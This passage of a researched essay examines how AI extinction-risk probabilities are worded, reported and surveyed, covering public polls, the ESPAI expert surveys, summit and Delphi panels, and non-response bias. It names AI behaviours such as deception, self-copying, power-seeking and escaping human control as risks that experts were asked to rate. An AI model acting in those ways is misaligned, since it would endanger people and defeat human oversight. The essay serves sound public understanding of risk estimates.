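Teigen's experiments on "can" and "will" help explain why a warning can sound like a prediction. In one, participants saw how long a sample of batteries had lasted and completed sentences about what a battery "can" or "will" do. They chose longer times for "can" than for "will", typically the longest in the sample. Shops use "can" the same way when they announce that prices can fall by up to 70%. People use "can" and "could" for the extreme of what might happen, so these words give little information about what usually happens.

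Listeners don't always realize that a speaker who says something "can" happen may mean an extreme outcome. Teigen and Petra Filkuková's 2013 paper describes predictions of what can happen as "extreme, but believed to be probable". If the same holds for AI, a researcher who says it could kill everyone may mean the worst outcome they take seriously, while the audience thinks they mean a fairly probable one. However, the experiments used ordinary quantities whose range people could see, whereas human extinction has no past cases to look at.

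Listeners may also infer a higher probability than the one stated because they assume the speaker is being tactful. Teigen describes research on doctors who say that a tumour is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, and patients often recognise the understatement. Someone who listens to AI researchers as they would to a doctor with bad news will take "could" to mean "probably will". Coxon encouraged this reading with his remark about executives who voice their fear only in private. But it makes little sense to read Hubinger's post this way, because he gave his own numerical estimate.

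Expressions of probability also differ in which outcome they make people think about, a property Teigen calls directionality. He and Wibecke Brun told participants about a woman considering a new treatment for migraine. Nearly everyone advised her to try it when told there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only a third did when told this was "quite uncertain", although people take both phrases to mean a probability of about 30% to 35%. Among participants who saw only a number, 58% advised her to try it.

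A person who puts the risk at 15% can honestly say either "AI could kill everyone" or "humanity will probably survive the decade," but the first directs attention to the deaths and the second to survival. Numbers are more neutral than words, but not completely neutral. Teigen reports that when the outcome is bad, even a low percentage mostly makes people think of reasons why it would happen.

### Ten percent inside and outside a lab

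Axios suggests that part of the shock came from AI labs using percentages differently from the public. In a lab, a 10% chance of doom "can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology", while the percentages people see elsewhere are usually based on past data, such as the rate of side effects in a drug trial. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety admitting, just before takeoff, that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe.

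People inside the labs probably don't consider 10% small. Neel Nanda, who works in one, called it "ridiculously high". Experts on deadly hazards don't generally dismiss such numbers either. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche forecasts in Scotland, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. The lowest answer was that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. One explanation the study offers is that some forecasters consider even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche high.

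The comparison with Boeing is partly fair and partly misleading, mainly because a crash risk applies to each flight, while Hubinger's 10% covers a whole decade. Airlines repeat flights thousands of times a day, and a 10% risk on each would give a passenger a 65% chance of crashing within ten flights. Axios got this right by writing about the next generation of aircraft, but a reader who pictures the scene will imagine being on one of today's planes, and Hubinger considers the risk from today's models low. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* gets the unit wrong when it likens Dario Amodei's estimate to a one-in-four chance that your car explodes "every time you turned the key". At that rate, someone who drove to work and back for a week would almost certainly die.

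Aviation risks are also estimated from a huge record of flights, while Hubinger's figure is a judgement. This difference does little to weaken the comparison, since no regulator would let a new plane carry passengers if its chance of catastrophe was put at one in ten, even if that number was only a guess.

People do sometimes accept a 10% risk of death. A patient with a failing heart may choose an operation that kills one patient in ten because the alternative is worse. Whether AI is more like the flight or the operation depends on what it offers and what happens without it. But both the passenger and the patient can refuse the risk. If AI kills everyone, that includes people who never used it and would have voted against building it, so in that respect the aircraft comparison is too favorable to the AI companies.

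### What the polls asked

American pollsters were asking about AI and the end of humanity well before Coxon resigned. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports surveys for Yahoo News and POLITICO. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll for the magazine The Argument. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out three weeks after Hubinger's post.

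| Poll | Date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | 27% thought it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI |
| POLITICO/Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity |
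| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival |

The figures in the last column aren't comparable enough to show a trend. The polls that found 53% and 27% used different words for the outcome and sampled different groups, and "somewhat likely" is an easy answer to give, so the drop probably doesn't mean that half of the worried people stopped worrying over the winter. SmarterArticles says that the September news "did move the numbers", but the 53% and 63% it cites come from different questions, one about what is likely and the other about risk.

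The most mildly worded question got the most agreement. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival, and a person can have that concern without expecting anyone to die. An earlier YouGov survey asked whether people were concerned that a technology *will* cause the end of the human race, and only 41% were. That question covered every technology, including nuclear weapons, so one would expect more concern. The news in September may explain some of the gap, but the wording probably explains much of it.

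"Moderate risk" is also hard to interpret. Teigen cites a health authority that recommended calling a medical risk "high" above 1% and "moderate" between 0.01% and 1%. But students and even doctors took "high risk" to mean roughly 40% to 50%, and "low risk" to mean 5% to 10%. An American who agreed exactly with Hubinger might therefore have told POLITICO's pollsters that the risk was moderate, or even low.

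The 63% in that poll consists of 26% who saw a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, 20% who saw a significant risk and 17% who thought it almost certain. That last group and the people in the Yahoo survey who called destruction "very likely" are far more pessimistic than Hubinger, unless they were thinking of the very distant future. The Yahoo survey took place eleven months before he posted, so the pessimism in it can't come from misreading him.

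Journalists also reworded the poll results. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) stays close to what the POLITICO respondents said. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described seeing a risk as fear, and Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, described it as terror. Android Central reported from the Yahoo poll that most Americans think AI "will destroy humanity", although many of them had only called this somewhat likely. None of these polls asked for a probability, so if 53% of people call an outcome likely, that does not mean it has a 53% chance of happening.

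Polls that repeat a question in the same words are better evidence of change. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Of the two groups, only liberals seem to be persuaded by warnings from the heads of AI companies. The research firm Engagious tested messages that cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and found them "fairly convincing to liberals" but not to conservatives (*AI message testing August 2026*, 2026).

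### Belief without action

If a quarter or more of Americans think AI will probably end humanity, their behaviour is puzzling. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some 25% of voters called extinction likely but did not name AI, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who called it likely. SmarterArticles adds that 85% of the chatbot users in the Yahoo survey found chatbots at least somewhat helpful, and that the largest protest specifically about AI safety, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people.

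One explanation is that people answer with little thought. Someone who has never considered the subject gets a question from a pollster, remembers a film or a headline, and picks "somewhat likely". Nothing depends on the answer, and nobody asks a follow-up question. Such an answer reflects the person's attitude to AI more than what they expect to happen.

But most of the behaviour is compatible with real belief. An office worker who gave up chatbots would lose several hours a week and lower the chance of extinction by practically nothing. Attending a march would also take time and have practically no effect on the risk. People also live on earthquake faults without talking about it every day. And the polls named no date, so a respondent may have meant that AI will wipe out humanity in three hundred years, which would give them little reason to change how they live now.

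The ranking of issues is harder to explain away, since it takes no effort to tell a pollster that AI is your top concern. Voters may choose issues they think politicians can fix, or whatever is hurting them now, such as rent. But the ranking still suggests that for most of these people "likely" doesn't mean what it would mean if a doctor said it about their own death. Jain's headline that they "don't care" overstates this, since they only put two other issues first.

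SmarterArticles also points out that Gallup's list of national worries in March 2026 didn't include AI. This is weak evidence, because people can't rate a worry that isn't on the list.

Support for regulation doesn't show whether people believe AI could cause extinction either. Engagious found that people supported the six policies it tested whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 47% wanted development to slow down, while 30% wanted it to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. But people can want such rules for reasons other than fear of extinction. In the same poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, against 33% who were more concerned about autonomous AI, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of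 AI companies.

### Experiments on hearing the argument

Some critics worry that warnings about extinction will make the public stop caring about AI's present harms, such as biased hiring software and fake videos. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they randomly assigned people to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. In every group, people worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

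Random assignment makes this good evidence about the short-term effect of headlines. It is weaker evidence about public debate over several years, because newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time for new laws, even if individual readers can worry about two things at once.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), a much smaller study of a longer argument, compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 people at a Harvard event gave before and after it. At the event, in March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

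The question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies develop AI largely without outside interference. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% band before the event and in the 60% to 80% band afterwards. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Of the rest, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

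| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who knew little about the subject changed their views the most and gained the most confidence in their answers. They may have learned something the others already knew, or a skilled speaker may have the most influence on people who don't yet know the counterarguments. The before-and-after design can't separate these explanations, and the drop among experts comes from just two people.

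The high numbers also don't represent public opinion, because these people chose to spend an evening on a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The question behind the high numbers also pushed answers up by including disempowerment and assuming that nobody interferes with the companies. The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, the speaker was one of its two authors, and people who have just listened to someone argue for an hour may feel some pressure to agree, even anonymously.

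The answer sheet also labelled the band from 5% to 20% "unlikely" and the band from 20% to 40% "possible but unlikely", labels that Hubinger's readers might have found useful. Someone at Harvard who thought AI had a 15% chance of ending or permanently disempowering humanity would have had to tick "unlikely", but hardly anyone used that word about Hubinger's estimate in September.

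## What numbers do AI researchers give when surveyed?

In the latest large survey of AI researchers, more than half put at least a 10% chance on AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The research group AI Impacts collected the answers in 2024 and published them in September 2026. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the 1,580 respondents had all presented papers at big AI conferences and that most were academics with no company affiliation. About 72% of them thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority.

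The question combines extinction with disempowerment, which people would survive. The majority would include a researcher who gave disempowerment 9% and extinction 1%, as well as one who gave extinction 10% and disempowerment 0%. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was for every human dying within a decade, a much stronger claim than these researchers accepted.

This was the fourth round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts ran the earlier rounds in 2016, 2022 and 2023, with nearly identical questions.

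### How AI Impacts ran the 2023 survey

For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024) tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. AI researchers publish most of their work at conferences, so a paper at one of these is comparable to a paper in a leading journal in other sciences. The team collected about 21,800 names and found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

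A person needed only a published paper, on any topic, to qualify, so most respondents work on making AI more capable or useful, and few specialise in its dangers. Only about one in ten told AI Impacts that they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The researchers first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another. Many more people in the paid group responded, so the researchers offered $50 to everyone. They closed the survey on 24 October 2023, nine days after sending the main batch of invitations.

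To cover many topics without making the survey too long, the researchers gave each person a random selection of questions. A question may therefore have only 650 answers even though 2,778 people took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that people answered 96% of the ordinary questions they saw, on average, so they did not skip questions en masse, as some readers have assumed. Because the questions were assigned at random, the 650 people who answered should resemble the whole group.

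### The questions and the answers

Nearly all respondents answered a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They had to assume that such machines will eventually exist and divide 100% probability among five kinds of outcome. The table summarizes the 2,704 answers. The median is the middle answer when they are sorted from lowest to highest, and the mean is the average.

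| Long-run effect on humanity | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as people soon living far better lives | 10% | 23% |
| Good overall | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad overall | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 9% |

These probabilities are conditional on the machines being built. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. A typical respondent was unsure whether the outcome would be good or bad, and few expected either paradise or doom.

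"Extremely bad" is vague, so AI Impacts also asked each person one of three more specific questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause or the time period.

| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances", no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
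| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The 100-year limit lowered the mean only slightly, from 16.2% to 14.4%. Taken at face value, those averages put almost nine-tenths of the risk within the next century. This fits the respondents' combined forecast, which gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence would be feasible by 2047. But Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years, and getting a ten-year figure from these answers requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time.

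The answers about losing control are harder to explain. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so its probability can't be higher than the probability for all the ways together. Yet among people who got this wording, the mean answer was three percentage points higher and the median was twice as high. Each person saw only one wording, so no one contradicted themselves. But with groups this large, a gap this big between the means would arise by chance less than once in a hundred surveys. The most likely explanation is that naming a specific danger made it easier to imagine.

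Depending on the wording, 41% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more. The 51% must be for the wording about losing control, because only that wording had a median as high as 10%. On the broader question about the effects of high-level machine intelligence, 38% gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 10%, and one in ten gave them at least 25%.

Answers varied widely. Grace and colleagues report that for the question about "future AI advances" with no time limit, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. Since no answer can be below zero, the top of that range was at least 19%, and a quarter of respondents gave that much or more. By the same reasoning, a quarter gave at least 29% for the question about losing control.

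### Why the mean is three times the median

A mean of 16% and a median of 5% can describe the same set of answers. Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities (all invented):

0%, 1%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 35%, 80%

The two middle answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The ten answers add up to 160%, so the mean is 16%. Four of the ten answers are at least 10%, close to the share in the real survey.

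The researcher who said 80% accounts for half of the sum of all the answers. If that person changed their answer to 10%, the mean would drop from 16% to 9%, while the median would stay at 5%. No low answer can pull the mean down as much, because a probability can't go below zero. When most people give small probabilities and a few give large ones, the mean is well above the median.

The median is the better guide to what a typical AI researcher thinks. Someone who considers every respondent equally credible and wants a single probability for their own decisions should use the mean, just as a person with two equally credible experts should average their estimates. Saying that "AI researchers think there is a 16% chance" is misleading because most of them gave a much lower number than that mean, but it is equally misleading to quote the 5% median as if hardly anyone gave a higher number.

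### Changes since 2016

The medians hardly moved between 2016 and 2023.

| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, given high-level machine intelligence | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | Not asked | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | Not asked | 10% | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | Not asked | Not asked | 5% |

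Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability respondents gave for extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave such outcomes at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. But the means for extinction or disempowerment changed little, from 15.7% to 16.2% for AI advances in general and from 20.5% to 19.4% for losing control of AI. The 2022 figures for these last two questions are less precise because only 149 and 162 people answered them.

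The stability is surprising, because researchers' expectations about progress changed a lot. In 2022 their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060, and a year later the date was 2047. In the meantime, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out and the Center for AI Safety had published its statement on extinction. Yet on average researchers didn't become more worried, even though the earlier date would give the world less time to prepare. The change in who was surveyed probably doesn't explain this. AI Impacts invited authors from two venues in 2022 and from six in 2023, but respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest.

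It is unclear whether the 2024 round breaks the pattern. If more than half of respondents gave at least 10%, the median was at least 10% too, but Alexander doesn't mention which wording of the question this result comes from. If it was the one about losing control, opinion may not have changed, since 51% had already given at least 10% in 2023. If it was one of the other two, the median has at least doubled. The answers about safety research suggest a small change at most, since the share who wanted it to have higher priority rose from 70% to 72%.

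Alexander thinks current numbers would probably be higher. The answers are two years old, and in autumn 2026 many researchers spoke publicly about their fears for the first time. But the numbers may not have risen, since the medians in the 2023 round were unchanged after a year of rapid progress and prominent warnings.

### What respondents thought about the steps

Grace and colleagues also asked about several ideas used to argue that AI could escape human control. Respondents took most of these ideas seriously, though few were confident about them.

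The median respondent thought it about as likely as not that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. In this argument, AI would do nearly all research, including research on AI, and technological progress would become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, but a 60% chance within thirty years.

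Respondents also rated the alignment problem, summarised in the words of the computer scientist Stuart Russell: with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of those asked, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But most did not consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

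Respondents also rated how likely each of eleven traits was to appear in at least some of the best AI systems in 2043. About 82% thought it likely or very likely that some of these systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance. Many arguments that AI could cause extinction depend on that trait, so doubts about it may help explain why most researchers give numbers nearer 5% than 50%. The published averages can't confirm this, because they don't show whether the people who doubted that AI would seek power also gave low probabilities.

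People can also use AI to cause mass death deliberately. AI Impacts asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, and 73% of respondents chose substantial or extreme concern for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. False information ranked highest, at 86%. These answers don't show whether respondents were concerned about a scenario because it is likely or because it would be terrible. False information may have ranked first because deepfakes are already visibly spreading, even though few people expect them to kill most of humanity.

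### Whether researchers want to slow down

In the newest survey result, reported in November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

Two earlier surveys found less support for slowing down. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% of respondents said slower global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose a faster one. O'Donovan and colleagues published a survey of more than 4,200 AI researchers in 2025, with a response rate of 4%. According to Tech Brew (2025), four in ten of those researchers thought AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% favoured pushing ahead.

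These figures (35%, 40% and more than half) come from different questions, so they can't establish that researchers have become steadily more cautious, though they may have. Someone happy with the current speed can still object to developing AI "as quickly as possible", so O'Donovan's 40% may include people who would not have asked for a slowdown in the ESPAI. Sandle's figure concerns only the most advanced systems and includes people who want to stop, which was not an option in the ESPAI.

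Like the figures on public support for regulation, none of these figures measures how likely the respondents think a catastrophe is. A researcher might put the risk of extinction at 10% and still want to go faster, in the hope that AI will cure diseases that kill millions of people every year. Tech Brew reported that researchers who considered human-level AI inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to think that its benefits outweigh its risks.

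### People who lead work on existential risk

People whose careers focus on such dangers give much higher numbers. In February 2026, organisers surveyed people who were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Among the 59 respondents who let the organisers publish their answers, the median probability for "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

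The median is five times the ESPAI's median for the next 100 years. Some of this difference is due to who took part. People who think the danger is negligible rarely devote their careers to it, and the organisers decided whom to invite. Campaigners against nuclear weapons would presumably also give unusually high estimates of the risk of nuclear war. But the respondents have thought about the question for longer than most AI researchers, so their opinions may be better informed. The median alone can't show whether this selection or their knowledge of the subject matters more.

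Even this group disagreed widely. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine of the 59 people gave 70% or more. The middle half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, so a quarter of these specialists gave 14% or less, which is no higher than many ordinary AI researchers gave.

The question also didn't mention AI. It covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause, including nuclear war and natural pandemics. The 25% is therefore not strictly an estimate of the risk from AI, though most respondents probably had AI in mind.

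Some respondents' comments show how much the word "disempowerment" affects the estimates. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that this might not make the future bad. Another would not count AI systems running the world as disempowerment if they did so in line with what humans would want on reflection. A third thought full extinction would be hard to cause, and mostly feared indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation had collapsed. Two people could therefore both answer 25% but disagree about whether anyone would die.

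### A million deaths or a hundred billion dollars

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about the period from late 2025 to late 2030. According to MIT Sloan, the panel included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers and technologists, which made it broader than the ESPAI's.

The survey used the Delphi method, which collects opinions over several rounds, in this case three. The experts gave anonymous ratings with their reasons, read what the others had written, and could then revise their answers. This lets people correct misunderstandings and learn from each other without a famous professor's reputation influencing the others. The experts rated 24 risks, from false information to AI-designed weapons, by spreading their probability over five levels of severity, the highest of which was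 "catastrophic".

Assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception, designing weapons or copying themselves. The panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from competition between developers, which may lead them to release unsafe systems, at 16.6%. In a second scenario, in which people take practical precautions, the number of risks above 10% fell to five, but all 24 stayed above 5%.

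These numbers are higher than the ESPAI's and cover only five years, but the threshold for "catastrophic" was much lower than extinction. A risk counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, caused more than $100 billion in financial losses, or did civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina did over $100 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. A million deaths, though an enormous tragedy, would be about one person in 8,000 worldwide.

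Two of the five risks that stayed above 10% despite precautions were environmental harm and "inequality & unemployment". Unemployment can easily cost $100 billion without killing a million people, so the experts who rated it were probably thinking mainly of financial or social damage. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify. They add that the thresholds may not be equally bad, since a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

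The 24 probabilities can't be combined into one either, because the risks overlap heavily. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18) if 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, but these risks aren't independent. If terrorists used AI to build a biological weapon, for example, that could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons attack. Competition between developers would cause harm mostly by making other risks on the list worse.

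### Which surveys asked about most people dying?

None of these surveys asked AI researchers how likely it is that AI will kill most people.

| Survey | Outcome | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2024 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment from AI | Not given in Alexander's report | More than half gave at least 10% |
| ESPAI 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment from AI | Next 100 years | Median 5%, mean 14.4% |
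| ESPAI 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment from AI | No limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | Five years | Mean of up to 21.5% for a single risk |

The probability that AI kills most people could be lower or higher than the answer a researcher gave in ESPAI. It could be lower because the answer may be mostly about disempowerment, which need not kill anyone. It could be higher because most people could die without either extinction or permanent disempowerment, for example if someone used AI to make a virus that killed five billion people and the survivors rebuilt their societies. The answer is an upper limit only for extinction, so a respondent who said 5% can't consistently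 think that the chance of everyone dying is more than 5%.

Any event that killed most people would also kill more than a million, so given the Delphi results, the panel can't consistently put the chance that dangerous AI capabilities will kill most people by late 2030 above 21.5%. Its members may believe the chance is a tiny fraction of that.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* comes closest to asking about mass death. Experts estimated the risk of an AI-related catastrophe that kills 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people. Their forecasts imply that the risk is about five times as high if AI advances rapidly as if it advances slowly. In the rapid case, they attribute roughly two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI. Forecasters disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach that size, and some expected smaller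 disasters to frighten governments into imposing safeguards first.

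## How far can those survey answers be trusted?

The ESPAI is good evidence that many AI researchers worry about extinction or disempowerment, but its percentages are rough. Most of the people AI Impacts invited in 2023 didn't answer, the questions left a lot unspecified, and someone who writes "5%" may mean a much smaller probability. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of the survey, replied to the main criticisms in October 2025, some more convincingly than others.

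### Researchers who didn't answer

A 15% response rate is low, but fairly normal for a survey this size. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, and an expected rate of around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A low rate does little harm if the people who answer think like the people who don't. But if worried researchers were more willing to take part, the results would exaggerate how worried the field is, a problem called non-response bias.

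It wouldn't take much of this bias to change the best-known result. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, which is why the median was 5%. Suppose AI Impacts had got an answer from everyone, and let *q* be the share of the missing 85% who would have given at least 5%. The share for the whole group would then be

0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × *q*

The median for respondents and non-respondents together would be 5% or above only if at least 48.6% of non-respondents would have given an answer of 5% or more. If non-respondents were ten percentage points less likely than respondents to give such an answer, the combined median would fall below 5%.

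| Non-respondents who would give at least 5% (assumed) | Share of everyone invited | Median for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 58%, the same as respondents | 58% | At least 5% |
| 49% | 50% | Just reaches 5% |
| 29%, half the respondents' share | 33% | Below 5% |
| None | 9% | 0%, if they all answered 0% |

The mean is less sensitive to non-response. Respondents gave an average probability of 16.2% to extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances". If non-respondents would have averaged half that, the mean for everyone invited would be about 9%.

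Whether the median would fall depends on why people didn't answer. The invitation didn't mention risk, so few can have ignored it because they disliked questions about extinction. People could look at three pages of questions before they had to answer any, and only the third page mentioned extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a link to explain why they were declining. Only 12 did, and two of them said they worried about the effects of such research, such as support for slowing AI down.

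Dropouts can't explain the result either. In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the final page. AI Impacts calculated that the medians would still be 5% even if the people who left early and those who skipped the extinction question were the least worried of all.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her survey invitation because she doesn't generally do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspects that such surveys attract junior people, who get less email or are keener to be heard. The $50 payment might also attract them, since it means more to a student than to a professor. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability people gave to extremely bad outcomes, so having too many junior researchers in the sample wouldn't change that result much.

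People who work on AI safety were probably more likely to take part. Grace says they are often enthusiastic about the survey, and that a handful wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents said the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. Even if all of these people gave at least 5%, so did 53% of the other respondents.

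Grace's best evidence against response bias comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about these impacts, meaning the topic had come up in a few conversations at most. Their median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. People who have barely considered a danger are unlikely to fill in a survey because they fear it. Some bias is still possible, because among researchers who had thought little about the subject, those who didn't answer may have been more dismissive than those who did.

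Another result makes it unlikely that campaigners dominated the sample. Grace and colleagues asked to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, and 55% of respondents answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

Some biases push the other way. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were less likely to respond than average, and those who responded gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of ways to predict AI progress, warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

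The Harvard event shows how much answers can differ when people know the subject in advance. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from the ESPAI, but their audience's median answer before the talk was about ten times the AI researchers'. They attribute the gap partly to self-selection, though they had also changed the question's wording and asked it more than two years later.

Other teams' surveys offer a check on the ESPAI's results. In 2019, one team invited 2,652 authors from two of the conferences that the ESPAI also uses, and 524 (20%) took part. The median respondent gave extremely bad outcomes a 2% chance. In 2022, another team surveyed researchers in computational linguistics, and 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The true median among all the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2023 could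 plausibly be closer to 3% than to 5%. But there is little sign that the survey is so biased that the typical researcher really puts the risk near zero.

### What the questions left open

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that the survey emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. He also objected that the scenarios didn't make clear what the AI could do or when it would exist. He said such vague ideas draw attention away from more urgent problems.

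The main question doesn't specify how AI would cause a catastrophe. One respondent may have imagined an engineered virus and another a slow transfer of power to machines, and we can't tell which from their answers. But a question about the total risk has to leave the cause open, just as a doctor estimating a patient's chance of dying within five years has to include every cause of death.

Naming a specific cause might also have raised the estimates, since the average was higher for the question about losing control of AI than for the general question. This may be an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific scenario to be more likely than a general one that includes it.

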